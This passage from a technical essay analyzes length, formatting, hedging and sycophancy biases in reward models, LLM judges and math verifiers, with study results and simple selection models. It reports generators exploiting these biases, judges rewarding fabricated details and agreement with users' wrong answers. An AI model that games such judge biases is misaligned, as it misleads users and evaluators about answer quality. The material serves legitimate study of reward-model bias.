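Premise 1 is a claim about a particular judge, and it is false for some current reward models, which score long answers too low. Where it does hold, the size of the effect can vary with answer length. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) fitted a flexible curve to their reward models' scores. Scores rose steadily with length among short answers, leveled off among longer ones and sometimes fell slightly among the longest. The curve describes a correlation, so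 it may partly reflect differences in content between short and long answers.

Premise 3 restates the selection rule, but length can affect the choice only if the candidates differ in length. If the generator always writes about 200 words, even a large bonus per word will rarely change which candidate wins.

The conclusion is too strong. A judge that rewards length usually rewards quality as well, so the answers it selects can be both longer and better than a random candidate. The premises imply only that the length effect will sometimes make the judge choose a longer answer over a better one.

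### Four tests of the second premise

Padding is the clearest case, because restating each sentence of a correct answer in different words makes the answer longer but no more useful. The padded answer may even be worse, since it takes longer to read, so a judge that scores it slightly lower is not making a mistake. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets judges take length into account, as long as wordiness alone does not make them prefer an incorrect answer.

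One test of length bias uses three solutions to each grade-school math problem: a correct one averaging 171 words, an incorrect one averaging 184, and a wordier version of the correct one averaging 477. A judge without length bias should rank the wordy correct solution above the incorrect one as often as it does the original. If it ranks the wordy version higher more often, it favors length, and if less often, it penalizes length.

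Premise 2 does not apply to restoring the missing end of a truncated answer, which makes the answer longer and better by adding content. Truncation can also make the within-prompt correlation between length and score misleadingly negative. If the generator stops at a fixed limit, the truncated answers are the longest candidates, and a judge that correctly marks them down for lacking a conclusion will produce this negative correlation.

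Adding correct detail also changes the content, and the value of that detail depends on the question. Someone deciding whether to lease a car may need to know that leases often limit mileage. Someone who asks what year the Titanic sank probably doesn't need a list of its lifeboats. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) includes an example where the question is whether a certain tweet is offensive. GPT-4, as the judge, preferred an answer of more than 500 words, while the human raters preferred a much shorter one.

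When a user has asked for brevity, extra length lowers quality even if every added sentence is true, but the shortest answer is not always the best. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) examined what models leave out when they know that a user prefers short answers. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the median answer shrank from 478 words to 84. The share of optional items it included fell from 45% to 23%, but the share of items critical to the user's decision also fell, from 88% to 70%. The shorter length explains only part of this loss, because at equal length the model was still about 10 percentage points more likely to miss a critical item when it knew the preference. A judge choosing among brief answers should therefore credit a longer one for keeping a critical warning.

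Premise 2 is most secure for padding, where it is nearly true by definition. But the candidates in a real selection are separate answers with different content, not padded copies of one another.

### The objection that length carries information

Hu and colleagues argue that what looks like a preference for length is mostly a preference for information. They divide an answer's quality, as a given annotator sees it, into two parts:

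perceived quality ∝ desirability + information mass.

Desirability covers properties such as correctness, consistency and freedom from toxic language, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured by its conditional entropy, and tends to grow with length.

In one experiment, GPT-4 answered 805 questions in several styles and also judged each answer against a standard one. Answers pasted three times in a row were three times as long but contained no more information, and they won less than half of their comparisons. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also did poorly. Detailed answers won 66% of the time and concise ones 16%.

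Human raters agreed with the judge, preferring the detailed answers 62% of the time and the concise ones 11%. A common statistical adjustment for length changed the judge's figures to 54% and 35%, further from the human ones. If the raters' preferences reflect true quality, the adjustment overcorrected by removing a real signal along with any bias.

These results are from a 2023 model, but the objection doesn't depend on that model. People often want detail, and detail takes words, so a judge that favors longer candidates may be giving people what they want. The same study found a limit to this preference. The judge's win rate rose from 21% for answers of about 150 words to 71% for answers of about 700, then fell to 67% at about 900, although the measured information kept increasing.

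### Why information is not the same as quality

This account equates quality with whatever the annotator prefers. It can explain why a judge or rater likes long answers, but not whether they are right to. The human ratings help only to the extent that the answer people pick when they read two is the one they would pick on reflection, or the one that serves them best. In medicine, it isn't always. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that winning answers in clinical comparisons were systematically longer, but that preference was negatively associated with quality on the criteria that matter for safety.

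A judge can also reward information that is false. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) studied judges that compare answers to questions about images. When people preferred the less informative answer, it was usually because the more informative one was wrong. On one benchmark, GPT-4o's rate of agreement with people was 59 percentage points higher when they preferred the more informative answer than when they preferred the less informative one.

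Making the answers equal in length reduced this gap only to 45 points, so most of it was not due to length. In one example, the question asks for the name of a park, but the name is not visible in the image. A judge preferred an answer with a wrong name over one that said the name was not visible. When the same model answered the question directly, it correctly replied that the name could not be determined. It could evidently detect that the name was missing, but as a judge it gave more weight to the specific answer.

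A judge can fairly score longer answers higher when they contain more useful information, so a correlation between length and score is not always bias. But the judge should credit that information only once, with no bonus for length.

### What preference data cannot settle

It is often impossible to tell from preference data how much of the preference for length is deserved, because several estimates fit the data equally well. Suppose the two answers in every training pair differ only in how many useful facts they contain, and each fact takes 50 words. Raters choose as if each extra fact were worth one point.

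A reward model that gives one point per fact and nothing for length fits these choices perfectly. So do a model that gives one point per 50 words and nothing for facts, and a model that gives half a point per fact and half a point per 50 words. All three assign the same probability to every recorded choice, so collecting more pairs of this kind would not distinguish them. They differ only in how they score padding. Adding 50 empty words to an answer raises its score by 0, 1 and 0.5 points respectively.

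Real data are less extreme but still ambiguous. In the test data that Zhao and colleagues used, the preferred answer was the longer one in 58% of pairs, but the labels do not record why. Lamparth and colleagues add that length can be related to quality in several ways at once. A longer answer may be more complete, but it may also hedge or flatter more. They conclude that separating these effects requires evidence beyond preferences, such as controlled changes to the answers or trusted labels of quality.

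A researcher can easily pad an answer and score it again to see how much the added length changes the judge's score, but this doesn't show how much that length is worth to the reader. Asking raters to compare padded answers with the originals would only partly help. If they chose the padded ones, someone would still have to decide whether to treat that preference as fair or as a bias.

### A linear model of selection with a length bonus

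A simple model shows what a pure length bonus does. For the candidates of one prompt, let

score = quality + 0.5 × length + noise,

where quality, length and noise are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Independence means that longer candidates are on average neither better nor worse than shorter ones.

The variance of the score is 1 + 0.25 + 1 = 2.25, so its standard deviation is 1.5. The score's correlation with quality is 1/1.5, or 0.67, and its correlation with length is 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. Write m_N for the expected maximum of N independent standard normal variables. The winning score is on average m_N standard deviations above the mean, and length follows in proportion to its correlation with the score:

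expected length of the selected answer = within-prompt correlation × m_N,

in standard deviations above the average candidate. The same rule, with the correlation between score and quality, gives the expected quality.

| N | m_N | Gain in quality | Gain in length | Gain in quality without the length term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.18 | 0.59 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.56 | 0.78 | 1.66 |

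If the standard deviation of length is 100 words, best-of-64 selection makes answers 78 words longer on average. The length term reduces the gain in quality by about 6% at every N. With the biased judge, it takes about 95 candidates to match the quality that the unbiased judge achieves with 64. Some of the selection favors length instead of quality, but quality keeps rising with N, so this is length bias without judge hacking.

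Quality still rises with N under a stronger bias of the same kind. With a coefficient of 2 instead of 0.5, the selected answer at N = 64 is 1.91 standard deviations longer than average, and the gain in quality drops to 0.96.

The length bonus can even improve selection. If length and quality have a correlation of 0.5 and the coefficient stays at 0.5, the gain in quality at N = 64 is 1.77 with the length term and 1.66 without it. The judge's estimate of quality is noisy, and length adds information about quality, which is the basis of the information objection. Even without the length term, the selected answers are 0.83 standard deviations longer than average because better candidates tend to be longer, so longer winners don't prove that the judge is biased. Lamparth and colleagues derive a related result for training, in which removing a length term lowers true reward when length and quality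 are positively correlated.

### What it takes for quality to fall

In this model, selection makes answers worse only if the score is negatively correlated with quality. If b is the coefficient on length and ρ is the correlation between length and quality, the covariance of score and quality is 1 + bρ, which is negative only when bρ is below −1. For that to happen, the judge must give a standard deviation of length more weight than a standard deviation of quality, and longer candidates must be considerably worse. With b = 2 and ρ = −0.6, the answer selected from 64 candidates is on average 0.25 standard deviations worse than a random pick.

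In that case quality falls from the second candidate onward. The linear model cannot produce quality that rises and then falls, because expected quality is always a fixed multiple of m_N. That pattern could arise if the scores of incorrect answers vary more than those of correct ones, as described in the previous section, or if a few candidates are extremely long. With a few extremely long candidates, the length bonus acts like a heavy-tailed error, and the longest candidate scores highest almost regardless of its quality.

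Quality can also rise and then fall as N grows if extra length helps up to a point and then hurts, while the judge keeps rewarding it. Suppose the judge's score is content + length + noise, again with three independent standard normals, and true quality is content − 0.5 × length². Answers of average length are then best. Compared with a random pick, the selected answer gains 0.50 in quality at N = 4 and about 0.62 near N = 20, where the gain peaks. The gain falls to 0.57 at N = 64 and 0.27 at N = 1,000, although the selected answer's judge score keeps rising.

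## Which lengths, formats and tones current judges prefer

Preference data tilt mildly toward long answers. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. The answers people chose averaged 192 words, and the ones they rejected 160. In AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a reference model's, the winning answers averaged 325 words and the losing ones 239. Lamparth and colleagues cite an estimate that always picking the longer answer would match about 57% of people's choices in Chatbot Arena and 58% in PRISM.

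A 57% win rate for the longer answer corresponds to a lead of only 0.28 points under the Bradley-Terry formula. That lead can still determine the ranking if the reward model has learned little else from its data, as was often the case with early reward models.

### Length in early reward models

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets: web questions with human labels, technical questions labeled by upvotes, and conversations with machine-made labels. On web questions, the reward model agreed with held-out labels only 61.5% of the time, and its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with answer length within a batch.

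They then trained generators against these reward models. Answers to web questions grew from 100 tokens to 230, and 98% of the increase in reward came from the shift to longer answers rather than from higher scores at a given length. Length accounted for about 73% of the increase on conversations and 47% on technical questions, where the answers were already close to the maximum length.

Next they replaced the learned reward with a formula that looks only at length,

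reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|,

where L is a target somewhat above the generator's usual length. An automatic evaluator designed to imitate human raters compared the trained generators with the original one. The generators trained on length alone won 56% of comparisons on web questions, 59% on technical questions and 64% on conversations. Those trained on the learned rewards won 58%, 58% and 63%. A formula that ignored content had reproduced nearly all of the measured improvement.

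Selecting answers by length worked less well than training for length. When Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers from the original generator and kept the longest, it won 48%, 57% and 52% of comparisons on the same three datasets. On web questions and conversations, these answers were longer than those of the length-trained generators but won less often, so training must have changed more than length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving far from the original generator ruled out repetitive filler and pushed the model toward more descriptive answers. Choosing the longest candidate has no such effect, and on two of the three datasets it did about as well as picking at random.

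### Newer reward models often penalize wordiness

Reward models from 2025 no longer share a simple preference for length. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on concise, wordy and incorrect solutions to questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. One is a 2023 model built on DeBERTa, a small language model that predates modern chatbots. The other four, three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and one from the Allen Institute for AI, score at or near the top of RewardBench 2.

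The table shows the share of questions on which each model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, and the within-prompt correlations between score and length that Lamparth and colleagues report for the same models before any correction. The correlations come from 64 candidates that a small Llama model wrote for each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts and 807 GSM8K questions.

| Reward model | Correct solution wins, concise | Correct solution wins, wordy | Within-prompt correlation, AlpacaEval | Within-prompt correlation, GSM8K |
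|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +0.168 | +0.297 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | +0.088 | −0.024 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | +0.065 | −0.005 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | +0.134 | +0.022 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −0.061 | +0.030 |

The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the two solutions were similar in length. It picked the correct solution 84% of the time when that solution was much longer, so it was mostly choosing by length.

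By contrast, the four newer models' accuracy fell by 8 to 25 percentage points when the correct solution became wordy. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the extra words turned a win for the correct solution into a loss on at least a quarter of the questions. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that the developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers, which would mean that the curation overcorrected.

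Some of the drop may be deserved, because a language model wrote the wordy versions under instructions to add explanation and context, and it may have introduced mistakes or irrelevant material. But unless it often introduced serious errors, such faults can't justify scoring an incorrect solution above a correct one.

### Why the two tests can disagree

On AlpacaEval, all three Skywork models scored longer candidates somewhat higher, although they penalized wordy solutions in the GSM8K test. The same judge can do both because ordinary candidates differ in content as well as length.

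Suppose a judge adds 1 point for each useful fact in an answer and subtracts 0.5 points for every 100 words. If a fact takes 50 words to state, an answer with one more fact scores 0.75 points higher. Among candidates for the same prompt that differ mainly in how many facts they contain, the longer ones will score higher, so length and score will correlate positively even though the judge penalizes length. But stretching a solution from 171 words to 477 without adding facts lowers its score by about 1.5 points.

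The amount of added length may also matter. The wordy solutions were nearly three times as long as the concise ones, and few candidates from one generator are likely to differ that much. A judge might reward length within the usual range and penalize it beyond that, a pattern much like the curves that Zhao and colleagues fitted.

The type of task also matters, since detail is more often useful in answers to AlpacaEval's open-ended requests than in grade-school arithmetic. But task type can't be the whole explanation, because AllenAI-Llama-8B had a slightly positive correlation even on GSM8K candidates.

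Of the two tests, the within-prompt correlation better predicts how long the selected answers will be. A pooled correlation can contradict both. Fein and colleagues found a pooled rank correlation of +0.37 for AllenAI-Llama-8B on RewardBench 2 answers, although this model penalized wordiness the most and had a negative within-prompt correlation on AlpacaEval.

### How much these correlations change the selected answer

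In the linear model of the previous section, the selected answer's extra length is the within-prompt correlation times m_N, which is 2.34 at N = 64. The AlpacaEval correlations then imply these shifts:

| Reward model | Shift in standard deviations | Shift in words, if one standard deviation is 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.39 | +39 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.31 | +31 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.21 | +21 |
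| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.15 | +15 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.14 | −14 |

On GSM8K, the shift would be about 70 words for DeBERTa and no more than 7 words in either direction for the newer models.

The loss in quality would be smaller still. If the whole correlation, c, reflects bias and length is unrelated to quality, the bias multiplies the gain from selection by √(1 − c²). The loss is then about 0.9% of the gain for Skywork-Llama-8B (c = 0.134) and 4.5% for DeBERTa on GSM8K (c = 0.297).

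These estimates may be too low, because opposite effects on different prompts can cancel out in the average. A judge with a correlation of +0.3 on half the prompts and −0.3 on the other half averages zero, but it still selects unusually long answers on some prompts and unusually short ones on others. The linear model also assumes that score relates to length in the same way among the top candidates as among the rest. A judge that penalizes only very wordy answers, for example, could reject the best candidate when it is very long.

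### Benchmarks that vary the style of an answer

RM-Bench tests reward models on pairs of correct and incorrect answers that vary in length and formatting. In the Easy pairs, the correct answer is longer or uses more markdown (symbols that produce headings, lists and bold text). In the Normal pairs, the two answers match in style, and in the Hard pairs, the incorrect answer is longer or uses more markdown. A judge that ignored style would do equally well on all three.

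*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) introduces the Skywork models in the tables above and reports their accuracy. The first row shows a 2024 model from the same developer.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
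| Skywork-Llama-8B, 40-million-pair version | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

On Hard pairs, the 2024 model picked the incorrect answer more often than the correct one. Its accuracy fell 47 points from Easy to Hard pairs, compared with 4 points for the best of the newer models. The smaller 2025 models still depend heavily on style. Skywork-Qwen-8B, for example, lost 22 points.

Much of this dependence seems to come from the training data. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on the preference data released with the 2024 Skywork models and got 87.6%, 70.6% and 42.4%, almost exactly the same scores as the 27-billion-parameter model. The underlying language model also matters. A Llama-based reward model from the same 2024 series scored only 70.5% on Easy pairs and 49.3% on Hard ones.

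The Skywork-V2 models therefore penalize wordy solutions on GSM8K but favor the more elaborate answers on RM-Bench. Formatting may explain the difference, since the elaborate RM-Bench answers can have headings and lists as well as more words, and a judge can penalize padding but still reward formatting.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared reward models with people directly, using pairs of answers built so that one version had more of a particular feature. The reward models preferred the longer version in 60% of pairs, while people preferred it in 34%. The reward models preferred the version with more jargon in 48% of pairs, compared with 21% for people. They also chose the vaguer version about 61% of the time. Since most people chose the shorter version, a wish for more information among human readers can't explain the reward models' preference for length on these pairs.

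### LLM judges differ on length

LLM judges' preferences also vary by model. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five judges on 50 pairs of answers, where one answer was an expanded version of the other and about 2.8 times as long. The judges could declare a tie, which Soumik treats as the unbiased verdict. A judge's bias score is the share of pairs where it chose the longer answer minus the share where it chose the shorter one. Soumik used the same kind of score for pairs of answers with identical content, one in markdown and the other in plain prose.

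| Judge | Longer minus shorter | Markdown minus plain prose |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Three judges preferred longer answers, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned toward shorter ones. The evidence for Claude's preference is weak because the test used only 50 pairs. Its score of −0.12 means it chose the shorter answer six more times than the longer one, which could be chance unless most of its verdicts were ties. Llama's score corresponds to a margin of 22 pairs.

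Soumik also used 25 pairs in which the shorter answer was a truncated copy of the longer one. All five judges picked the complete answer at least 88% of the time. This is useful evidence that Claude and GPT-4o do not simply favor short answers. It is weak evidence about the other three, because a judge that always chose the longer answer would get every pair right.

Length had a larger effect in a study of news summaries. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four open-weight models summarize 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. Four LLM judges, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, then compared the summaries in pairs. The longer summary won about 74% of the decided pairs, although winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer than losers.

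The researchers then set each summary a target of one-tenth of its article's length and had the models revise until a program confirmed that the word count was close enough. This reduced the average length gap between winner and loser to about one word. The longer summary won 57% of decided pairs, and the correlation between the length gap and the verdict fell from 0.25 to 0.16.

The judges probably weren't responding to a single extra word. The model that writes slightly longer summaries may also write better ones, which would keep length and preference correlated. The drop from 74% to 57% is also hard to interpret, because shortening a summary usually removes information that may have deserved credit. Zarei and colleagues measured how consistent the judges were but did not compare them with human readers, so their results can't separate a preference for length from a preference for quality.

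The LLM judges in both studies date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may behave differently. Soumik's five judges disagreed about length, so a newer judge's length preference is hard to predict from those of older models.

### Lists, bold text and other formatting

The five judges Soumik tested agreed more on formatting than on length. All of them preferred markdown to plain prose, four of them strongly. Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter answers and strongly preferred markdown. Llama was the only judge whose length score was higher than its formatting score.

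Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so some preference for it may be fair. To check, Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs, and they chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, four of the model judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time, while GPT-4o was close to the human rate at 53%. The sample is small, but a gap of up to 40 points is too large to dismiss.

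Older judges had similar preferences for individual features. Zhang and colleagues removed a feature, such as bold text, from answers that contained it and asked each judge to compare the two versions, using 200 pairs per feature. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with the feature 90% of the time for bold text, 87% for links, 87% for emojis and 76% for lists. The reward model ArmoRM preferred bold text 98% of the time but was neutral about lists and chose the version with a link only 27% of the time. In some of their examples, bold text led GPT-4 to choose an answer with worse content.

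Win rates like these measure how consistently a judge prefers a feature, not how much the feature adds to the score. If two answers differ only in bold text, a bonus for bold that is too small to affect best-of-N selection is still enough to make the bolded answer win every time.

When the bonus is large enough to matter, selecting from more candidates amplifies its effect. Suppose half the candidates use bold text, the judge adds half a standard deviation to their scores, and scores otherwise follow the same normal distribution. The selected answer then uses bold text 57% of the time with two candidates, 63% with four, and 77% with 64.

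### How few biased examples it takes

A reward model can learn a formatting preference from very little data. Zhang and colleagues deleted every pair in the preference dataset UltraFeedback that contained the feature they wanted to study. They then added a few pairs in which only the preferred answer had the feature, and trained a reward model on the mixture.

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Win rate of bold text, when the added pairs favor bold | Win rate of lists, when the added pairs favor lists |
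|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The smallest addition, on the order of 100 pairs, moved the preference for lists from neutral to 71.5%. So few pairs were probably enough because they all favored lists and the original data no longer contained any evidence about lists to contradict them. Real preference data usually contain counterexamples, so the same number of biased pairs might have less effect there.

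Deleting every example of a feature from the training pairs also doesn't guarantee a neutral judge. With no bold text in its training pairs, the reward model still preferred bold in 57.5% of 200 test pairs, about two standard errors above 50%. The preference could come from the underlying language model, which had seen plenty of formatted text before reward training.

Zhang and colleagues report that both best-of-N selection and training readily exploit these preferences. In one training experiment, the biased reward models ranked five answers to each prompt, and the generator learned from the highest- and lowest-ranked answers. The generator already used bold text and lists often, and it used them even more after training. The researchers' explanation is that changing an answer's format is easier than improving its content. Similarly, in best-of-N selection, well-formatted candidates may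 be much more common than candidates with better answers.

### Order, when candidates are close

In Soumik's study, no judge's preference for the first of two identical answers exceeded 0.04. Soumik concludes that position bias has become negligible and that formatting now matters much more.

That conclusion holds only for judges that can declare a tie, which is the obvious verdict on two identical answers. Zarei and colleagues made their judges choose between summaries of similar length, and swapping the order of the summaries reversed the verdict on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. The judges usually favored whichever summary was placed next to the article. A tournament among good candidates is closer to this forced choice, because the leading candidates are often similar and the system must return one.

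### Hedged answers and agreement with the user

Reward models also respond to tone. Fein and colleagues tested expressions of uncertainty by comparing "The answer is …" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is …". They argue that a good judge should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged incorrect one, and a plain incorrect one last.

All five reward models broke this order. Across four sets of questions, hedging the correct answer lowered its win rate against an incorrect one by an average of 23 percentage points. The drop was 9 points for DeBERTa and 23 to 31 points for the newer models. On a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, every model scored a plain incorrect answer above a hedged correct one more than half the time. When both answers were incorrect, the three Skywork models scored the plain one higher in 76% to 99% of cases.

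A penalty for hedging could still be useful in practice if generators hedge mostly when they are wrong. These tests added the same phrase to correct and incorrect answers, so the phrase carried no information about correctness, but hedging in real candidates might. However, when a question is hard for the generator, some candidates will express uncertainty and others will not, and a judge with this penalty tends to choose one that sounds certain.

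The penalty for expressing uncertainty may come from human raters. Studies surveyed by Lamparth and colleagues found that raters mark down answers that express uncertainty and notice fewer factual errors in assertive ones. The survey also reports that reward models score an otherwise identical answer higher when it ends by stating higher confidence.

Judges that penalize hedging do not necessarily reward emphatic language. In a test included with *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, a Skywork model scored more confident wording lower and ArmoRM scored it higher. The test used only two pairs, so it is weak evidence at most.

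Agreement with the user can also outweigh correctness. Fein and colleagues took questions whose answers a reward model had ranked correctly and added a statement that the user believed a wrong answer. Skywork-Qwen-8B preferred the user's wrong answer 24% of the time, AllenAI-Llama-8B 58% and DeBERTa 63%. In best-of-N selection, this bias favors candidates that agree with a mistake in the prompt.

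### The styles of particular language models

Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models favor the writing of particular language models. To measure how closely an answer resembled the typical writing of each of ten language models, they calculated how probable the answer was under that model compared with the other nine. They then correlated this measure with the reward models' scores for 4,800 answers to 2,400 prompts.

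The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but some were larger. All five reward models gave higher scores to answers that resembled the writing of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The three Skywork models gave lower scores to answers that resembled the writing of two older Llama 2 models, with correlations from −0.08 to −0.21.

These are pooled correlations, and newer language models may write better answers, so part of the pattern may reflect quality. The preference has little effect on selection when one generator writes all the candidates, because their styles are similar. It matters more when several models each contribute a candidate, as in the software-repair experiment of Kwok and colleagues, because the judge may then favor one model's attempts for their style.

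### Preferences that nobody thought to test for

All these studies tested features that the researchers had chosen in advance. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) instead had a language model propose possible biases and refine them based on the results. The method needs only the reward model's scores, not access to its internal workings.

Lamparth and colleagues describe an audit of Skywork-Llama-8B, the leader on RewardBench 2. A program rewrote answers to add a feature without changing their length, and both the reward model and a frontier LLM judge scored the rewrites. Of 17 candidate features, the reward model favored 10 that the LLM judge disfavored. These 10 included triple spaces between words, an invented quotation from a named official and made-up supporting details.

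The LLM judge used here as a proxy for true quality has its own preferences, but few readers would want fabricated quotations or triple spaces. A preference for triple spaces should rarely affect which answer wins, because language models almost never put three spaces between words. Made-up details are much more common and vary between candidates, so a judge that rewards them can select a fabricated answer over an accurate one of the same length. Adjusting for length would not prevent this.

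## Verifiers for mathematics, code and agents: what they mistake for correctness

A mathematics problem has a known answer and a program either passes its tests or fails them, whereas it is a matter of judgment whether a summary deserves its extra words. For mathematics and code, researchers can therefore count how often a verifier prefers a wrong solution. They can also change the verifier's input to find out what its score depends on.

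### Search that discards unfinished solutions

Best-of-N selection scores candidates only once they are complete, whereas verifier-guided search uses the verifier to drop unpromising solutions before the generator finishes them. Yu, Li and Wang (2025) studied a simple version in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*. At each step, the generator writes eight continuations of every surviving partial solution, the verifier scores them all, and the search keeps the b highest-scoring ones (4 out of 32 when b = 4). The search ends with b complete solutions.

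Yu and colleagues compared these with b solutions sampled independently, without a verifier. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution among the b. Coverage is the highest accuracy that a final selection could reach. The generators were two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath. One verifier was a process reward model, and the other was an outcome value model, which estimated the chance that a partial solution would end in the right answer.

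With a single solution, search with the process reward model raised coverage on GSM8K by more than 20 percentage points over independent sampling. Independent sampling had overtaken it by 16 solutions and led by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, a set of competition problems, independent sampling overtook search with the value model at 4 solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. The table gives the lead of search over independent sampling for DeepSeekMath, in percentage points.

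| MATH problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process model, 1 solution | Process model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, with no level 5 problems in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Yu and colleagues traced most failures to the verifier. They completed each partial solution several times and counted it as valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches with the value model, valid partial solutions existed at some step but the verifier kept none of them. This test is lenient because it counts a partial solution as valid even if it succeeds only once in 16 attempts, and a good verifier might reasonably rank such a solution low.

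Discarding is also permanent, so small errors add up. If each cut has a 3% chance of removing every valid partial solution, ten cuts will remove them all on 26% of problems. When the researchers chose the survivors partly at random, a valid partial solution survived more often, by 1.6 to 11.8 points depending on the problems and the amount of randomness. On the harder sets, a nearly uniform draw helped more than one that stayed close to the verifier's ranking, perhaps because the top-ranked partial solutions often shared the same mistake.

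The coverage of search kept rising with more solutions, though more slowly, whereas Yano and colleagues analyzed falling accuracy. Yu and colleagues did not measure how well someone without an answer key would choose among the 32 solutions. Search also yields solutions that share the same few beginnings, which lowers coverage even if the verifier's errors are random. The experiment is good evidence that verifiers discard usable work, but weaker evidence that search makes the final answer worse.

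### Scoring a solution without the question

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested which parts of the input determine a verifier's score. They sampled 32 solutions to each mathematics question, scored them with a process reward model, then removed or changed part of the input and scored them again.

Removing the question changed the scores least. Replacing it with a different question changed them more, and altering the numbers in it could change them even more, especially on GSM8K. Among the deletions, removing all the steps and leaving only the final answer had the largest effect.

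They also used the altered inputs for best-of-16 selection. The table shows average accuracy on four problem sets, for a generator that got 64.4% without selection.

| What the verifier read | Verifier with 1.5 billion parameters | Verifier with 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Question and full solution | 66.5% | 67.4% |
| Full solution only | 66.1% | 67.2% |
| Question and second half of solution | 65.5% | 66.4% |
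| Question and first half of solution | 64.6% | 64.5% |
| Full solution with the wrong question | 65.4% | 64.7% |

Selection gained only 2 or 3 points, so small differences between rows mean little. On one set, with eight candidates, the smaller verifier did better without the question (86.4% against 84.6%). But hiding the question removed very little of the gain overall, which suggests that the verifiers did not rely heavily on the question.

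A worked solution usually repeats the numbers and the goal of the question, so a verifier can check whether the steps are consistent without seeing the question. This check is useful because many wrong answers come from a slip in the working. It fails when a solution is consistent but answers a different question, such as when it correctly calculates the total cost instead of the cost per person.

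The large change in scores when steps are missing is harder to interpret. Cutting the second half of a solution also removes its answer, which should affect a good verifier's score. A final answer is equally correct without its working, but a verifier can't confirm it without solving the problem. Still, the scores depend heavily on a complete, orderly derivation, which a wrong solution can also have.

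The effect of hiding the question may depend on the number of candidates, because a larger pool is more likely to include a coherent solution to the wrong problem. Hiding it did little harm at N = 16, but in the experiment by Gui and colleagues it made one reward model's accuracy decline at large N.

### How combining step scores creates a length effect

Multiplying the step scores, as Lightman and colleagues did, favors solutions with fewer steps. *VersaPRM* (2025) defines three other common rules, which take the lowest score, the last score or the mean.

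If every step scores 0.95, the product falls from 0.77 for 5 steps to 0.36 for 20, while the minimum and the mean stay at 0.95. But real step scores vary, so the minimum also tends to fall as steps are added, as it would if each score were drawn independently and uniformly between 0.90 and 1.00.

| Steps | Expected product | Expected minimum | Expected mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.917 | 0.95 |
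| 10 | 0.60 | 0.909 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.905 | 0.95 |

Even a small fall in the minimum step score can change which solution is selected, because selection depends only on which candidate scores higher. When a 5-step solution competes with a 20-step one, the lowest of the 25 step scores is equally likely to occur at any step, so 80% of the time it is in the longer solution and the shorter one wins. This holds for any continuous distribution of scores, as long as the steps are independent and equally good.

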